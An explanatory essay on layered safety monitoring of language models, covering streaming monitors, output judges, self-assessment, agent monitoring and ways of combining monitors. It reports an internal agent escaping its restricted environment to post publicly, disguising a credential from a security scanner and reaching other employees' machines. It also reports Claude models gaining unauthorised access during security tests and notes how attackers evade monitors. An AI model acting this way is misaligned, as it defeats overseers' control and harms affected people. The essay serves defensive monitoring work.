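Stopping after 18% of an answer is still late if the harm began in the first sentence. StreamGuard's figure has a similar weakness, because the first sentence of the answer was already harmful in 91% of the test cases, so a monitor that mostly reacted to the question could do well.

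Fang and colleagues compared the points where monitors stopped an answer with the tokens that human annotators marked as explicitly harmful. They used 300 answers in which the harmful passage was easy to locate. NExT-Guard's stopping points had roughly the same distribution as the first marked tokens. The two monitors trained on token labels, the Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream, stopped far more often near the beginning, before the harmful content appeared. Fang and colleagues think these monitors react to individual keywords.

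This comparison is useful, but it shows only where stops fall overall, not the gap within each answer. NExT-Guard could stop some answers too early and others too late and still match the distribution. More importantly, stopping a harmful answer early is not a mistake in itself, since the user sees less of it, but it becomes a mistake if the monitor also stops harmless answers that begin the same way.

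Ant Group built a benchmark for this case, SingStreamBench. Some of its answers open harmlessly and then turn harmful, while others continue harmlessly from such an opening or refuse a harmful question. On the 210 examples that people checked, the AUROC for individual tokens was between 0.87 and 0.89 for four versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream and 0.96 for SingProbe. On FineHarm, all five monitors scored about 0.95. This supports the suspicion that Qwen3Guard-Stream relies partly on the question or the opening, although Ant Group made both SingStreamBench and SingProbe.

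AUROC does not show when an alarm would sound. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) propose a better test in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. The builder sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of harmless answers triggers any alarm, then counts how often the first alarm on a bad answer comes before the point marked as the start of the problem.

De Negri and colleagues tried this on answers that fall into endless repetition, and the results show how misleading AUROC can be. A rule that flags only the last token of an answer that hits the length limit had an AUROC of about 0.999, although by then the loop has used up all the available tokens. Linear probes on three models each had an AUROC above 0.99, but they gave their first alarm before the loop in 66% of cases on one model, 59% on another and 26% on the third. The researchers leave harmful content to future work, so we don't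 know how the monitors in the table would do.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A monitor that checks every token has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and each error is independent of the others. The probability that it stops a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 0.095$$

A monitor that checks every token and wrongly flags 0.01% of them will wrongly stop 9.5% of 1,000-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token answers. To wrongly stop only 0.1% of 1,000-token answers, it can raise no more than about one false flag per million tokens. If it checks every ten tokens, it makes 100 checks per answer instead of 1,000, so the limit rises to about one false flag per 100,000 checks.

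In practice, false flags tend to come in runs, because neighbouring scores depend on almost the same text. If each run is 20 tokens long, the same rate of one false flag per 10,000 tokens produces a twentieth as many separate alarms, and the monitor stops about 0.5% of the 1,000-token answers. Depending on how correlated the flags are, that share can be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%. The per-token rate can't narrow this range, so the builder has to measure false alarms on complete answers.

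The builder can run the monitor on 1,000 harmless answers and record the highest score in each. To stop at most 1% of these answers, the builder sets the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score. The test answers need to be as long as real ones. De Negri and colleagues found that their probes flagged more tokens in longer harmless answers.

There is also a way to limit false alarms however often the monitor checks. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a sequential test that keeps updating the ratio

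$$M_t=\frac{\text{probability of the scores so far in a bad answer}}{\text{probability of the scores so far in a good answer}}$$

If the answer is good, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. An operator who accepts false alarms in 1% of good answers can therefore stop the answer when the ratio reaches 100. But the builder has to estimate both probabilities, and the reliability of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

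### Waiting for more evidence

Many monitors wait for more than one flag before raising an alarm. Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard both require two in a row. If false flags were independent, this would reduce false alarms in the example above from 9.5% of answers to about one answer in 100,000. But if 90% of false flags are followed by another, requiring two removes only a tenth of the false alarms.

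A moving average, like the one Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used for their probes, has a similar effect. Suppose each new token contributes 10% of the running score. A single score of 1 after a run of zeros raises the running score to just 0.1. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor stops the answer only after 16 consecutive scores of 1. Shorter false alarms therefore don't interrupt the answer, but the monitor also responds at least 16 tokens late when real harm starts suddenly.

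In the repetition tests, waiting for more flagged tokens in a row delayed the alarm, even though the longer wait allowed a lower threshold. De Negri and colleagues required one, 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row and reset the threshold each time to keep the false-alarm rate the same. For three probes on the model Mistral, the median first alarm came 44 to 108 tokens after the loop began when one flagged token was enough, and 80 to 114 tokens after it began when 64 were required.

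The Streaming Content Monitor stops an answer once it has flagged a total of *k* tokens. In the tests by Li and colleagues, raising *k* increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98% and reduced recall from 99% to 91%. Because the count never resets, the monitor is more likely to stop a long harmless answer than a short one. With *k* = 5 and an average of one independent false flag per 1,000 tokens, it would stop 0.4% of harmless answers with 1,000 tokens and 97% of those with 10,000. A builder who expects long answers should instead count only the flags within a recent window.

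A method from quality control called CUSUM solves this by letting evidence fade. It adds to a total when a token looks bad and subtracts when a token looks good, but the total never falls below zero. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested a learned version on false statements rather than harmful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, it reacted after 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught, compared with 31 for a linear detector that scored each token separately. A better, nonlinear score for single tokens cut the delay to 18 on its own. Accumulating evidence accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement, so builders should improve the score first.

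### When to show the text

The amount of harmful text that reaches the user depends on both the monitor and the release rule. For example, a model might write 50 tokens per second and produce a 500-token answer that turns harmful at token 201. The monitor checks the text every ten tokens, takes 36 milliseconds per check, and detects the harm after 30 harmful tokens.

| Release rule | Added wait before the first words | Harmful text the user sees |
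|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 10.04 seconds | None |
| Hold the latest 30 tokens | 0.64 seconds | None |
| Hold the latest 10 tokens | 0.24 seconds | 20 tokens |
| Stream and stop | None | About 32 tokens |
| Stream, judge at the end and retract | None | 300 tokens, the first of them for about 6 seconds |

With a buffer of *B* tokens, a generation speed of *v* and a check time of *c*, the user waits *B/v* + *c*. If the monitor needs *d* harmful tokens to recognise the harm, about *d* − *B* of them reach the user, or none if *B* is at least *d*. Without a buffer, the user sees all *d* tokens plus the *vc* tokens that the model writes during the check. A buffer can therefore compensate for late detection. In this example, holding 30 tokens protects the user as well as holding the entire answer, with a barely noticeable wait.

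This only works if the operator knows *d*, and almost none of the studies above measure it. Knowing the average *d* is not enough, because the monitor can take longer to detect harm in a disguised answer. If it needs 100 tokens, a 30-token buffer lets 70 through first. Holding the whole answer until it has been checked avoids this problem but, as *HaloGuard 2.0* notes, gives up the speed advantage of streaming. No release rule helps if the monitor misses the harm altogether.

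The checks also have to keep up with the model. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces. Pausing the model for a 36-millisecond check after every piece added 576 milliseconds. When the model kept writing during the checks, the total delay was 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because ten tokens took longer to write than to check. At 320 tokens per second, the checks fell slightly behind and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures measure the delay in finishing the answer and leave out the wait for the first words, so by this measure holding back the whole answer until it is checked also adds only 36 milliseconds.

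Streaming and stopping suits very fast monitors. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the monitors they tested, less time than Llama-3-8B took to write a token. In principle, such a monitor can check each token before the model writes the next one. The operator still needs to test the whole system, since network delays and faulty software can let more text through after the alarm.

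Retraction gives the weakest protection against harmful information, because the user has already seen the text and a program receiving it through an API may have saved it. But removing the text from the conversation stops the model from building on it in later turns, and retraction lets the operator use a slower, more careful judge.

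## Judging the answer once it is complete

An output judge reads the finished answer, so it does not need to predict how the text will continue. It also gives one verdict per answer, which avoids the false alarms that build up when a monitor checks every token. And it has time to work through a written policy and compare the answer with the request and the rest of the conversation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how much checking the answer adds to checking the prompt. On difficult biology cases, OpenAI's monitoring system had a recall of 87.7% for prompts, 89.7% for answers and 94.8% overall. In cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. The answer therefore seems to be slightly better evidence than the prompt, and in biology the overall system missed about half as many cases as the check on answers alone. OpenAI gives no false-positive rates with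 these figures, so different thresholds may explain part of the differences.

If the operator waits even longer, it can also use the user's reaction as evidence. Researchers at OpenAI had reasoning models read past conversations and look for signs in the users' replies that an answer had not helped them. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to build a monitor for, including some that the users did not notice. The method is less useful against deliberate misuse, because someone who asked for harmful help and got it has no reason to complain.

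### What an operator can do with a late verdict

What a late check can still prevent depends on how the operator uses the verdict.

| Use | When the verdict must arrive | Harm it can still prevent | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a buffered answer | Before release, usually within seconds | The whole answer | A harmless user gets a refusal |
| Retract an answer | As soon as possible after release | Further use of the text in the conversation | A harmless answer disappears |
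| Change how the model answers next | Before the next answer | Further help in the same conversation | Overcautious answers |
| Restrict or ban an account | Within hours or days | Further help to that user | A customer loses access |
| Alert people | Within minutes for a running agent, or days for an investigation | Whatever they can still stop | Staff time |
| Label training data for earlier stages | Before the next training run | Similar answers to other users | A wrong label that an earlier monitor learns |

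An operator can block some answers without delaying all of them. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, activation classifiers pause the text when the model seems about to write something harmful. A separate check then decides whether to block the answer or let it continue, so only users whose answers look suspicious have to wait.

A verdict can also change what the model does next. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes adding to the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it reads before the conversation) when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware.

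People who investigate can also act outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations run by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others, which Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It used the cases to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with authorities and other companies.

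Verdicts on completed answers can supply labels for probes and streaming monitors, which need many examples of real misuse. But a probe trained on a judge's verdicts also learns the judge's mistakes, so the two monitors miss the same cases.

Operators can also search stored transcripts again when they learn what to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because it left out the transcripts containing that incident, so a better judge would not have helped. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, about 2%. This search found the same four incidents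 and no others as serious.

### A model that assesses its own conversation

A separate judge has to read the whole conversation again, which takes a lot of computing when conversations are long. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic avoids this. After each of Claude's answers, software adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how high a priority it is for human review and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

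The method takes little extra computing because a language model stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, for every token it has processed. If the conversation has 20,000 tokens and the added instruction has 50, the model only has to process those 50 and write its verdict. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives more details. The verdict takes about ten tokens on average, presumably because harmless conversations need little explanation. The method adds under 2% to computing, compared with 23.7% for the separate classifiers Anthropic described in 2025. Users do not see the instruction or the verdict, and neither becomes part of the later conversation.

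On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another automated classifier, so the true recall could be lower or higher than 78%. A harmful conversation that both miss is not counted as a miss, while a harmless one that the stronger classifier flags by mistake is counted as a miss if self-assessment passes it.

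Harmful conversations are so rare that most flags at this rate will be false alarms. A single flag therefore cannot justify a penalty. Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its enforcement team.

Anthropic trained the skill in two steps. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, first wrote example assessments based on the company's safety policies, and Claude learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for assessments that had the right format, flagged the right conversations, named the right category and subcategory of harm, correctly recorded any refusal, and gave a priority close to the stronger model's. When Anthropic left cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, recall for the missing category hardly fell, so Claude seems to apply a general understanding of harm. It may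 still share the stronger model's blind spots.

A user who has manipulated the model into helping may also have manipulated the judge. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that small moderation models understand less but have not been exposed to the jailbreak that persuaded the main model.

凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026) reports Anthropic's own test of self-assessment on 24 prohibited tasks. Attackers succeeded in 79% of the tasks (19 of 24) without self-assessment, and in 54% when it blocked answers in real time. When it only recorded its verdicts, it flagged 21 of the 24 attempts. If the same 19 attacks succeeded during silent recording, it flagged at least 16 of them, because it missed only three attempts in total. So a model that has given harmful help will usually still report it.

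Blocking works less well because attackers can see which wording triggered the check and try another, whereas a silent flag reveals nothing. Training probably helps too. The examples included many conversations in which Claude had complied with a harmful request, but Anthropic trained only on the assessment at the end, so Claude learned to report such help without learning to give it.

This is fairly good evidence that self-assessment can detect misuse afterwards despite the objection. But 24 tasks is a small sample, and now that Anthropic has published the method, attackers can try to influence the hidden assessment as well as the answer. The objection is much stronger when the model itself misbehaves. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may judge its own actions leniently, and a model that had learned to deceive people could also report that nothing was wrong. Self-assessment has flagged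 several cases in which Claude exceeded its authority as an agent, but nobody knows how many it missed.

The method also depends heavily on the model's ability. At the same 1% false-positive rate, recall was about 16% for the smallest of four models Anthropic tested, 44% and 53% for the middle two, and 96% for the largest. An operator with a small model will need a separate judge.

Self-assessment has been in use since June 2026 and has found misuse that Anthropic's other monitors missed. According to 凤凰网, more than half of the offending organisations it identified had not triggered any other safeguard in the previous month. One API customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. These results justify adding self-assessment to a stack, but not removing the independent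 monitors, because a jailbreak aimed at the main model may leave them unaffected.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

A late check on an agent has to consider the whole run, because each action can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, the user had told it to post its results only to the messaging service Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them publicly on GitHub. In another, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

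OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the entire run so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The monitor has much of the context that a check made after the run would have, but it can still stop the next action.

OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model connected to its user's other machines and tried to connect to other employees' machines, all without good reason. OpenAI gives no recall figure, and a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the test does not establish how large the improvement was.

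The company's wider monitoring system has also grown. In March 2026, as IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports, a system built on the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed coding agents' actions and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers followed by a human response:

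1. **Activation probes.** Probes can cover all traffic, but a probe's score does not explain what went wrong.
2. **A model-based reviewer.** A language model can read the agent's work and point to the suspicious step.
3. **An investigative agent.** An agent can look for evidence beyond the text it was given, such as whether the user had permitted an action.
4. **Automated investigation.** Further automated work can establish how serious a case is and whether there are others like it.
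5. **Human response.** People can decide whether to stop the agent, withdraw access or change the safeguards.

The order resembles a cascade with people at the end. Human review matters most when the monitor can't tell whether an action was authorised. Deleting a folder, for example, may be what the user wanted.

OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the long-running model's safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. Such a report omits any incidents that every layer missed, so OpenAI also audits current internal traffic and tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. An audit needs a random sample of sessions that no monitor flagged. If reviewers examine 3,000 of them and find no problem, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged sessions contains a problem that reviewers would recognise.

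Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, tested the system as it stood in July and found several weaknesses.

### Harm that appears only across conversations

Some misuse consists of many requests that would each be acceptable from an ordinary user. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives the example of repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for software vulnerabilities on a large scale. Its automated systems look for such patterns across conversations. An account that reaches a set risk threshold may get a more thorough automated review, and sometimes a human review.

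OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced biology or hacking abilities, or ask the user to apply for a programme that gives vetted researchers more freedom. In more worrying cases, it can suspend or ban the account.

Combining verdicts can make a mediocre monitor much more useful. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and a user has 20 conversations in a day. If all 20 are harmless and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 18%, but the chance of three or more is only

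$$1-0.99^{20}-20(0.01)(0.99)^{19}-190(0.01)^2(0.99)^{18}\approx 0.001$$

If five of the conversations are harmful, the monitor has about a 93% chance of flagging at least three of them. An operator who reviews only users with three or more flags will therefore find most repeat offenders and needlessly review about one harmless user in 1,000.

But the errors are often not independent. A security researcher may ask legitimate questions about malware every day, and the monitor may flag them all for the same reason. Counting flags then makes one repeated mistake look like strong evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that enforcement by account is coarse and may affect valuable defensive work, which is one reason it has programmes for vetted users. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic can instead name an authorised security project in the self-assessment instruction, so that Claude passes work on that project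 but still flags other attacks.

Providers also have to judge the number of flags against the amount of traffic. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a customer with 10,000 harmless conversations would collect about 100 false flags. Many such customers are businesses whose own users all reach the model through one account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier for each user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole service.

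Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. A monitor that counts flags for each account separately will miss a campaign that keeps every account below the threshold, so the operator has to link the accounts first.

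All of these checks need a record of earlier conversations, or at least of earlier verdicts, but some business customers have agreements under which the AI company keeps none of their data. Anthropic built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for these customers, and it entered public beta in November 2026. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system helps customers find misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customers' own cloud storage.

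## Joining the checks into one decision

An operator with several monitors gets several scores for one exchange but must make one decision, whether to release the answer or refuse. Vetoes, cascades and score averaging can produce very different results from the same scores.

### Vetoes and cascades

Take two monitors with recalls *r*₁ and *r*₂ and false-positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂. Under a veto rule, a harmful exchange gets through only if both monitors miss it. If their errors are independent, the overall recall *R* and false-positive rate *F* are

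$$R=1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2),\qquad F=1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)\approx f_1+f_2$$

Two monitors that each catch 80% of harmful exchanges would together catch 96% if their errors were independent. But false refusals would also increase: if each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, two would refuse about 2% of them and five would refuse 4.9%. The gain in recall depends much more on independence than the increase in false refusals does. If both monitors miss the same 20% of harmful exchanges, the second adds no recall.

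In a cascade where only flagged exchanges go on, both monitors have to flag an exchange before the system refuses it:

$$R=r_1\,r_{2|1},\qquad F=f_1\,f_{2|1}$$

Here *r*₂|₁ is the second monitor's recall on the harmful exchanges that the first one flagged, and *f*₂|₁ is its false-positive rate on the harmless exchanges that the first one flagged. Overall recall cannot exceed *r*₁. If the first monitor catches 80% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 76%, and a perfect second monitor would raise that only to 80%.

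A second stage in this arrangement can remove false alarms, but it cannot raise recall and may lower it. In a test of 10,007 commands issued by AI agents, *SilentCall* (2026) found that a small classifier flagged every malicious command, along with 16% of the harmless ones. One of the language models that then reviewed the flagged commands cleared two malicious ones, so the two stages together caught fewer malicious commands than the classifier alone.

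The ceiling also applies when the first stage only chooses which monitors read a conversation. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a router that sends each conversation to specialist monitors for areas such as cybersecurity or physical harm. If the router classifies a conversation as harmless, no specialist reads it. With the same specialists, replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter router with a 4-billion-parameter one raised the F1 score for unsafe conversations from 88.7 to 91.5.

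If the monitors' errors are independent given the true label, a flag from one does not change the chance of a flag from the other among harmful exchanges or among harmless ones, so *r*₂|₁ equals *r*₂ and *f*₂|₁ equals *f*₂. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that this assumption often fails when both stages come from the same model family with different prompts. Even a small overlap in errors can greatly increase false refusals. Suppose the first stage flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the second normally flags 1%. If their errors are independent, the cascade refuses 0.1% of harmless exchanges. But if the second stage automatically repeats a tenth of the first stage's false alarms, it flags 10.9% of the harmless exchanges it receives, and the cascade refuses 1.09%.

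### Adding up the evidence

Vetoes and cascades discard information, because a score just below the threshold has the same effect as a score of zero. Combining the scores themselves avoids this. The natural unit for doing so is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common a score is in harmful and harmless exchanges:

$$\Lambda(s)=\frac{P(s\mid\text{harmful})}{P(s\mid\text{harmless})}$$

If 5% of harmful exchanges get a certain score but only 0.1% of harmless ones do, the likelihood ratio is 50, so that score multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by 50. If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, the odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:20.

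According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, flagging the exchanges with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest possible recall for any limit on the false-positive rate. A score's likelihood ratio is the recall gained by flagging that score, divided by the false-positive rate it adds. If a rule flags scores with a ratio of 5 and passes others with a ratio of 50, the operator can catch more harm for the same number of false refusals by flagging some of the 50s instead of some of the 5s.

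With two monitors, the ratio that matters is the one for the pair of scores. If the monitors are independent given the true label, the probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add:

$$\log\Lambda(s_1,s_2)=\log\Lambda_1(s_1)+\log\Lambda_2(s_2)$$

A threshold on this sum is then the best possible rule. Without independence it may no longer be the best, because the sum can count the same evidence twice. Suppose two nearly identical probes each give a ratio of 10 and a judge gives 1/50. Adding the logarithms gives a combined ratio of 10 × 10 / 50 = 2, which is evidence of harm. But the second probe only repeats the first, so the true ratio is about 10/50 = 0.2, which is evidence against harm. The sum can still rank exchanges correctly when monitors are dependent, for example when two equally good monitors have bell-shaped scores with the same correlation in harmful and harmless exchanges, but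 the operator has to reset the threshold.

Averaging raw scores between 0 and 1 is a rougher method because it barely distinguishes 0.999 from 0.99999, although as probabilities these mean odds of about 1,000 to 1 and 100,000 to 1. Converting each score *p* to log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before adding is usually better. For a well-calibrated monitor, the log odds equal the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) averaged the raw scores of a probe and a language model, acknowledging that this assumes comparable scales.

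A builder can also set the weights from data by fitting a logistic regression, the same kind of model as a linear probe, to the monitors' log odds on labelled exchanges. The regression can give little additional weight to a monitor that nearly copies another.

### One sample of traffic, three arrangements

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. A probe scores each prompt before the answer starts, and a judge scores the finished answer. Both monitors' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless exchanges. For harmful ones, the probe's curve is centred on 3 and the judge's on 4, which makes the judge the better monitor. The two scores are independent among harmful exchanges and among harmless ones. Scoring one exchange takes the judge one unit of computing and the probe 0.001.

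| Arrangement | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges refused | Computing, in units | When the system can stop the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 819 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | At the end |
| Veto, each monitor flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges | 903 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | Before the first word in 464 cases, otherwise at the end |
| Veto, each monitor flags 0.05% | 853 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Before the first word in 386 cases, otherwise at the end |
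| Cascade, probe escalates 10% of harmless exchanges | 912 | 1,000 | 102,000 | At the end |
| Score averaging, weighted for the best result | 972 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | At the end |

With false refusals held at 1,000, averaging catches the most and the veto rule gains surprisingly little over the judge alone. The veto has to split its allowance for false refusals between two monitors, so both need stricter thresholds. Its advantage is that the probe can refuse some requests before the model writes anything.

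The last two rows are both marked "at the end", but only averaging makes every answer wait for the judge or risk retraction. In the cascade, the probe has already cleared about 90% of exchanges before the first word, so those answers can stream freely and only the rest have to wait.

The operator can also combine the two methods by sending the same 10% to the judge and then using both scores to decide. This catches about 942 harmful exchanges and gets most of the benefit of averaging with a tenth of the computing. The probe's score is useful for more than filtering because it still provides information about the cases that reach the judge.

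All of these figures depend on the two scores being independent. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the same averaging rule catches only 846 harmful exchanges at 1,000 false refusals, hardly more than the judge alone. An operator who set the threshold assuming independence would also refuse about 5,500 harmless exchanges instead of 1,000. Multiplying published error rates together is therefore a poor way to predict a stack's performance.

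### What a cascade costs

The average cost per exchange is

$$C=c_1+e\,c_2,\qquad e=b\,r_1+(1-b)\,f_1$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages, *e* is the escalation rate and *b* is the share of traffic that is harmful. When *b* is tiny, *e* is almost equal to *f*₁. Nearly all the work of the second stage then consists of clearing harmless exchanges.

The formula shows why a stage that escalates can flag far more than one that refuses. In the example, the probe flags about 100,000 harmless exchanges. Passing them to the judge takes a tenth of the compute needed to judge everything, and 99% of them still go through. The best probe tested by McKenzie and colleagues caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. Recall is much higher at rates of 20% to 40%, which they consider reasonable if a flag only leads to a further check. But a cascade that escalates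 20% to 40% of exchanges uses that same share of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. This saving is useful but far smaller than the millionfold difference in compute between the probe and the language models.

A cascade saves computing only if *e* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂. This limit is easy to overlook when the first stage itself uses a fair amount of computing. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested a classifier with 147 million parameters in front of one with eight billion on multilingual prompts. The smaller model escalated any prompt on which its confidence was below a threshold. The times below are calculated with the computing-time formula from the paper's single-request measurements, 0.020 seconds for the small model and 0.051 for the large one.

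| Prompts sent to the large model | F1 | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 0.020 seconds |
| 43% | 77.4 | 0.042 seconds |
| 62% | 81.1 | 0.052 seconds |
| All, without the small model | 85.8 | 0.051 seconds |

When the cascade sends 62% of prompts to the large model, it is slightly slower and noticeably less accurate than the large model alone. At 43%, it saves about a fifth of the time and closes 57% of the gap in F1 between the two models. Sending a random 43% of prompts to the large model would presumably have closed about 43% of the gap, so the small model's confidence was only a modest guide to which prompts needed the large model. The time saving could be larger in a busy service, because the small model gets much faster when it processes many requests together, but Minko and colleagues don't report the equivalent figure for the large model.

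*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its cascade, GuardChain, costs $3.58 per million prompts when 20.3% of them reach the last stage. Of the two main stages, the earlier one costs $2.77 per million prompts and the last one costs $6.80. The $3.58 figure matches a calculation that counts only the last stage's cost for escalated prompts, but those prompts have already gone through the earlier stage. Counting both stages gives 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80 = $4.15, so the cascade reduces the cost of running the last stage on every prompt by a factor of 1.6, not the reported 1.9.

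A cascade that lowers cost can still add delay. GuardChain's middle stage runs on an ordinary processor, which is cheap to rent but took 49 milliseconds per prompt in one version. The last stage took 24 milliseconds on a graphics processor. On the traffic in that calculation, the whole cascade averaged 43 milliseconds, so sending every prompt straight to the last stage would have been faster on average.

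A cascade can also consist of parts of one probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe on *z*, the average of the model's activations over the prompt, and add terms that capture how entries of *z* act together:

$$s_n=w_0+w\cdot z+\sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,j}\,(u_{k,j}\cdot z)^k$$

The terms are trained one at a time, with the earlier ones frozen, so the probe gives a usable score after each term. If the score σ(*sₙ*) is close enough to 0 or 1, the calculation stops. Otherwise the probe adds the next term, up to the fifth power. With suitable cut-offs, stopping early often performed as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

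The full polynomial improved F1 over the linear probe by only 0.04 to 1.35 points on four models, so the later terms added little accuracy. Skipping them also saves little computation. All five terms together take about 257 times as much computation as the linear probe, but for a model with 27 billion parameters this is still only about 0.005% of the computation needed to process a single token. An operator who finds the later terms useful might as well run them on every prompt. Stopping early is worthwhile when the next stage is a language model.

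### Suspicious cases or uncertain cases

A cascade can escalate every exchange that scores above a threshold, or only those that score in a middle band. If it uses a band, the first stage passes low-scoring exchanges and refuses high-scoring ones by itself, as in the Gemini cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe.

If the cascade escalates everything suspicious, the second stage can correct the first stage's highest-scoring false alarms. A cascade that escalates only uncertain cases turns those false alarms into refusals, but it can stop the clearest cases before the first word of the answer. In the example above, suppose the probe refuses outright at a threshold that only 0.01% of harmless exchanges exceed. It then stops 236 harmful exchanges immediately. After a small adjustment to the judge's threshold, the cascade catches 920 harmful exchanges instead of 912, with the same 1,000 false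 refusals.

If the first stage gives a harmful exchange a very low score, neither design catches it. The exchange counts as neither suspicious nor uncertain, so it never reaches the second stage.

GuardChain shows how many attacks a pipeline can miss when its early stages misjudge them. Its first stage searches for fixed text patterns, its second classifies prompts by the words and letter combinations they contain, and its third is a small neural network. The second stage blocks prompts that score above 0.65, passes those below 0.35 and escalates the rest. Majhi and colleagues tested it on 3,196 attacks from sources not used in training. The first two stages classed 2,307 of them, or 72%, as harmless. Majhi and colleagues describe all of these as confident errors that never reached the third stage, but that stage caught 397 of them, so at least those must have reached it. The complete pipeline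 still missed 60% of the attacks.

The third stage by itself missed only 2.5% of the attacks. That somewhat overstates its advantage, because it also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test, while the pipeline flagged seven. But the pipeline's main problem is still that most of the attacks never reached its best monitor. Widening the band from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of 0.5 raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.57, which reduced misses near the boundary but did not help with confident ones.

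The pipeline also had trouble on familiar data, where the word-based classifier alone had an F1 of 0.968. Putting the pattern search in front of it reduced this to 0.909, and adding the neural network raised it only to 0.911. Majhi and colleagues do not break these errors down by stage, but the most likely cause is that the pattern search blocked harmless prompts containing a suspicious phrase, and no later stage could overrule it. For deliberately misspelled text, the paper reports F1 scores of both 0.94 and 0.43 for similar versions of the cascade with the same band, so it is hard to say how well the design handles such text.

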